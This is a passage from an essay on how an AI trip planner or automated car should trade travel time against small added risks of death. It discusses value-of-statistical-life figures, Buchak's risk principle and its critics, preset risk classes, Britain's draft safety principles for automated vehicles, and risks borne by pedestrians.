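| 1 in 100,000 | $6 million | Consumer markets and contingent valuation |
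| 1 in 10,000 | $600,000 | None |

For a saving of $60, the averages lead to different choices only when the added risk is between about 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 58,000. Choosing wrongly in that range also costs fairly little. At 1 in 100,000, a person with a λ of $8.4 million who takes the mountain road accepts $84 of risk to save $60, a loss of $24. A person with a λ of $3.5 million who takes the highway gives up $60 to avoid $35 of risk, a loss of $25. At 1 in 10,000, the first person would lose $780 by taking the mountain road.

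Small losses add up when one assistant serves many people. If a million users take the mountain road at 1 in 100,000, they save three million hours and, on average, ten of them die. The agreement at 1 in 10,000 is also uncertain, because the largest published correction for selective publication would cut the survey average to about $0.5 million, and a λ that low would favor the mountain road even at that risk.

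### Five rules for the middle case

An assistant needs some rule for the 1-in-100,000 case. Five possible rules give these results:

| Rule | λ applied | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One official value | $7.1 million, the OECD mean for high-income countries | Highway |
| A value for each setting | $3.5 million for a private trip, $8.4 million for a work trip | Mountain road if private, highway if for work |
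| The user's inferred value | $5.05 million, from the earlier example of speeding and refusing a job | Mountain road |
| A cautious default | $8.4 million, unless the user has said otherwise | Highway |
| Asking the user | Whatever the answer implies | Up to the user |

An official value is easy to publish and check, and it treats all users alike. But somebody has to choose it, and under the OECD's mean for all countries, $5.5 million, the mountain road would be the better choice. Governments have a reason to use a single value, since a regulator can't give each resident of a city different air, but an assistant can easily plan different trips for different people. A user with a λ of $3 million loses $30 each time an assistant using the official value keeps them on the highway.

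Using a separate value for each setting avoids applying an estimate based on roofers' wages to family holidays, but it can waste money. For example, the assistant would accept a 1-in-100,000 risk to save $60 on a family holiday on Saturday, then spend $80 to avoid an equal risk on a business trip on Monday. Doing the opposite on both days would leave the user with the same total risk and $20 more. This is a waste if the user cares only about the total risk of dying, but not if they mind risks at work more than risks on holiday. The assistant would need evidence about the user to know which applies.

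The inferred value uses such evidence but also depends on the model's assumptions. If the model assumes more noise in the same two choices, the estimate rises from $5.05 million to $10.25 million and the assistant picks the highway. If the user sped only because they misjudged the danger, their λ could be anywhere from $5 million to $8 million, a range that includes the break-even point. An assistant that tracks this uncertainty would detect that its evidence doesn't settle the choice and could then ask the user.

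Asking the user is worthwhile here because a minute of their time costs about 33 cents and a wrong guess could cost $25. For a shortcut that saves $2 at a 1-in-3-million risk, the break-even λ is still $6 million, but a wrong guess costs only about 80 cents, so the assistant would do better to ask once and apply the answer to similar trips. A car that must brake or swerve within half a second has no time to ask.

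The answer also depends on the user understanding the odds, and surveys show that people handle small probabilities badly. A comparison might help. At the US average fatality rate, driving 800 miles carries about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death, so the assistant could say that the shortcut adds roughly as much danger as driving 800 miles. It would have to describe the benefit just as plainly.

### Buchak's case for caution

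If the assistant can't ask and knows little about the user, it needs a default. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues for a cautious one. Her example is an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice will do nothing for a spasm, leaving moderate pain, and will slightly soothe a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either for themselves. For an acquaintance whose attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak thinks one should choose ice, unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

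In matters of ordinary taste, a majority preference can guide a choice made for someone else. Someone buying ice cream for an acquaintance can pick any flavor, and may sensibly pick chocolate after learning that most people prefer it. But it isn't acceptable to apply heat to a stranger just because most people would risk it, if a sizeable minority would refuse. Buchak therefore proposes a Risk Principle, under which someone choosing for another person should follow that person's attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise assume the most cautious reasonable one.

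Her reason is that people who end up worse off than they might have been are owed a justification, and a stronger one the worse their outcome. Telling someone in intense pain that it might have been a spasm is a weak justification. People who miss out on relief are owed some justification too, so she doesn't recommend considering only the worst possible outcome, which would keep an assistant from ever booking a trip.

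Buchak's theory of choice expresses caution in a formula. In standard expected utility theory, a possible gain counts in proportion to its probability p. Buchak replaces p with a function r(p), which for a cautious person might be p². Suppose a dull but stable job is worth 4 units of well-being. A risky start-up is worth at least 1, with an 80 percent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 percent chance of a further 2 and a 1 percent chance of 1 more on top. The standard value of the start-up is

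1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01

which narrowly beats the stable job. The cautious person's value is

1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10

so they keep the job. On the mountain road, squaring the probability of survival has the effect of doubling the small added risk of death. A person who would have a λ of $3.5 million under the standard theory would then act as if it were $7 million, and take the highway.

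A designer shouldn't apply this doubling to the OECD's averages. Economists estimate them from choices that already reflect people's caution, so doubling them would count it twice. It makes more sense to look for the highest λ that a reasonable person might have. Buchak doesn't say exactly where reasonable caution ends, though she would exclude someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident. The $8.4 million in the table may be too low for this purpose, because it is an average and many reasonable people will be more cautious than average.

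Clatterbuck and colleagues object that Buchak's principle accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than a client lowers the client's chance of losing money but also their chance of a comfortable retirement, and the client can fairly complain about the lost chance. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that treating exposure to losses as the worse harm already assumes the strong aversion to risk that the principle was supposed to justify.

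The lost gains can be large. If 100,000 users take the highway instead of the mountain road, they prevent one death on average and spend an extra 300,000 hours traveling, which is 34 years. Death is far worse than a long drive, but λ already includes that difference, so any further caution needs its own justification. One possible justification is that users can tell the assistant when it is too cautious, but a user who dies on the mountain road can't correct the opposite error. This supports a cautious default that users can easily change, but not an assistant that never mentions the faster road.

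A cautious default also has to specify which outcome it is cautious about. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a user who hates being late and whose car therefore drives 30 miles per hour over the limit to make sure they arrive on time.

Other critics reject Buchak's use of the principle to argue that society should give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, calls two of her premises untenable, including that people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone in society. *Rank-weighted utilitarianism and the veil of ignorance* argues that her approach can recommend choices that go against the preferences of every rational person affected. An assistant choosing for one user doesn't depend on this argument about society. A company setting a single default for its whole fleet comes closer to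 depending on it, and would struggle to defend a default that all its users wanted to change.

### Mirroring the user or offering preset limits

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) asks which attitude to risk people should use when they choose for others: any reasonable attitude, one particular attitude that morality requires, or the attitude of the person they are choosing for. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the answer for AI agents depends on the agent's job, and they describe two models.

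A proxy agent represents its user, as a lawyer or a personal assistant does. It might send emails and arrange meetings in the user's name, so it should take the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get a good result. Its developers test what works, then set or tightly limit its attitude to risk, and users choose among versions with known track records.

The choice between the models depends partly on whether people care about risk in itself. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who stakes a cautious client's savings on a wild bet and wins. The client is richer, but if they mind having their savings gambled, they have still lost something. A user could likewise arrive three hours early and still be angry to learn which road the assistant chose. Many people would probably want some say in a choice about their own life, even when a tool is making it.

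Developers could also combine the two models by letting an agent copy its user's risk attitude but blocking unreasonable ones, or by starting everyone at the same default and allowing small adjustments. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that matching users to a few preset risk classes may work better than learning each person's attitude in detail. The more reliable measures of risk attitude are too coarse to set a precise level for each person.

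Investment firms already work this way. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab of three model portfolios, with 30, 60 and 80 percent in stocks. From 1970 to 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000, $676,000 or $892,000, with maximum losses of 14, 32 and 44 percent. A customer can understand that choice without knowing decision theory. The menu also has limits, since none of the portfolios is all stocks.

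A trip planner could offer a similar menu. With time worth $20 an hour, three classes might look like this:

| Class | λ | Largest added risk per hour saved | Takes the mountain road at 1 in 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $12 million | 1 in 600,000 | No |
| Standard | $7 million | 1 in 350,000 | No |
| Fast | $3 million | 1 in 150,000 | Yes |

The mountain road adds a risk of 1 in 300,000 for each hour saved, so only the fast class allows it. Users lose little from coarse classes when their own λ is close to the preset one. For example, a user with a λ of $5.5 million who picks the standard class misses the mountain road but loses only $5. The menu doesn't remove the disagreement among the estimates, however. Someone still has to choose the three values, and many users will probably keep the company's default class.

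This menu shows users how much risk they are accepting, which Tesla's speed profiles do not. Clatterbuck and colleagues think developers owe users that information. In their view, a developer who never tests how an agent handles risk is negligent, and one who knows that a setting is unreasonably dangerous and sells it anyway is reckless.

### Legal floors for automated driving

A safety floor is a minimum level of safety that no user preference may lower. A planner with a floor first discards every option that falls below it, then uses λ to choose among the rest. Under the earlier speed formula, an owner with a λ of $2 million would drive at 126 km/h. If the floor includes Britain's motorway limit of 70 miles per hour, the car will go no faster than 113 km/h. An owner with a λ of $8.4 million would drive at 95 km/h with or without the floor.

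Britain is writing a minimum safety standard for automated cars into law. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to prepare principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

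The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set the minimum at the level of a careful and competent driver. The department considers this higher than an average driver's level, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. When developers use data from human drivers to show that a car is safe, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The draft therefore excludes much of the worst human driving before using human behavior as a standard. A company that trained a car on everybody's driving would have to do the same or find another way to reach the standard.

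The draft has ten principles, which include obeying speed limits, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. None gives a maximum number of deaths per mile. The department says that early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met a numerical target, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether a car should be on the road. The arithmetic supports this. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, put the British rate at one death per 192 million miles. A fleet exactly that dangerous would still have a 5 percent chance of going 575 million miles without a death:

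e^(−575/192) ≈ 0.05

So even a perfect record would need to be about that long to be strong evidence that a fleet was safer than average. The company would probably have updated the software many times by then.

Examiners will look at how a car behaves. Government agencies have adapted the framework that British driving examiners use to assess human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority takes a similar approach to automated lane-keeping and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

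Some respondents to the department thought the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired, while others feared that a higher one would delay cars that could save lives. In six public workshops the department commissioned, participants gave the standard moderate support but often found it ambiguous. They were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than average. The ambiguity matters for λ because a careful driver could reasonably choose either 95 or 113 km/h on a clear motorway. The floor rules out some speeds, but choosing between those two requires the other rules.

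Comments on the draft close on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government expects to complete the full legal framework by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026). Uber and the British company Wayve have already begun trials that carry passengers with human safety monitors in the cars, Katsianis (2026) reports in *Self-driving Ubers are now live on the streets of London*. The department cites research by Waymo, which found 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States. The London Assembly is unconvinced that American results will carry over to London's more complex roads, according to *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

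International rules use nearly the same standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require a system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The law firm Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that a system can't rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. That would seem to exclude a car that continuously retrains itself on its owner's habits while driving. A car with a few preset classes, all tested in advance, should comply more easily.

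These floors apply to how a car drives, not to whether a trip is worth its risk. If the three hours came from speeding, the British principles would forbid the speeding at any λ. If they came from taking a mountain road at a careful speed, the choice would remain open, unless the car wasn't designed to drive in snow.

### When other people bear the risk

So far the user has borne the added risk. Now suppose the shortcut runs through several villages, and the whole 1-in-100,000 risk falls on people walking there. The user still gains $60 of time and the villagers gain nothing, which affects each of the five rules:

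- **One official value.** The calculation stays the same. At $7.1 million per death, the risk costs $71 and the assistant takes the highway. But the rule now needs an official value of time as well. Otherwise a user whose time is worth $100 an hour would gain $300 from the shortcut, and the assistant would endanger the villagers because its user is rich.
- **A value for each setting.** The assistant needs a value that comes from people on foot. Wage studies and car purchases don't provide one.
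- **The user's inferred value.** This can still count the user's own risk, but it shows nothing about what the villagers would accept. If the user's driving shows no concern for pedestrians, a system that copied it would take the shortcut at any level of risk to them.
- **A cautious default.** The user can no longer switch it off. Buchak's principle makes an exception for people whose attitude to risk is known, but here those people are the villagers. She also holds that people may trade one of their own possible futures against another, while nobody may freely trade one person's well-being for someone else's.
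- **Asking the user.** The assistant would be asking the wrong person. Residents could answer in advance, for example through a citizens' jury that sets a speed limit.

Most real trips put both the user and other people at risk. An assistant could then use the user's λ for the user's share and a public value for everyone else's, and take the shortcut only if

value of time saved > (user's λ × user's added risk) + (public λ × others' added risk)

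Suppose the 1-in-100,000 risk is split equally, the user picked the fast class at $3 million, and the public value is $8.4 million. The user's share costs $15 and the villagers' share $42. The total of $57 is less than $60, so the assistant takes the shortcut. If the villagers bore all the risk, the risk would cost $84 and the assistant would take the highway. The assistant uses the public value for the villagers' risk whichever class the user picks.

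An option can pass a sum like this and still distribute risk badly. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve total road deaths, but where every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In a second case, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 percent, but every remaining one is caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They expect the public to reject both outcomes, and want separate checks for risks shifted onto vulnerable people and for driving that would count as negligent in a human. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, also ask whether the people who end up with more risk have agreed to it. They acknowledge that nobody asked those people to accept the risks of ordinary traffic either.

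The British draft limits the risk to each group of road users as well as the total risk. Under it, automated vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 European Commission report went further and recommended that no category of road user face a higher risk, even if the total falls. A fleet that lowered yearly deaths among car occupants from 1,000 to 700 but raised deaths among pedestrians from 300 to 310 would not meet the European recommendation. Whether it met the British standard would depend on whether a rise of about 3 percent is "disproportionate", a term the draft doesn't define.
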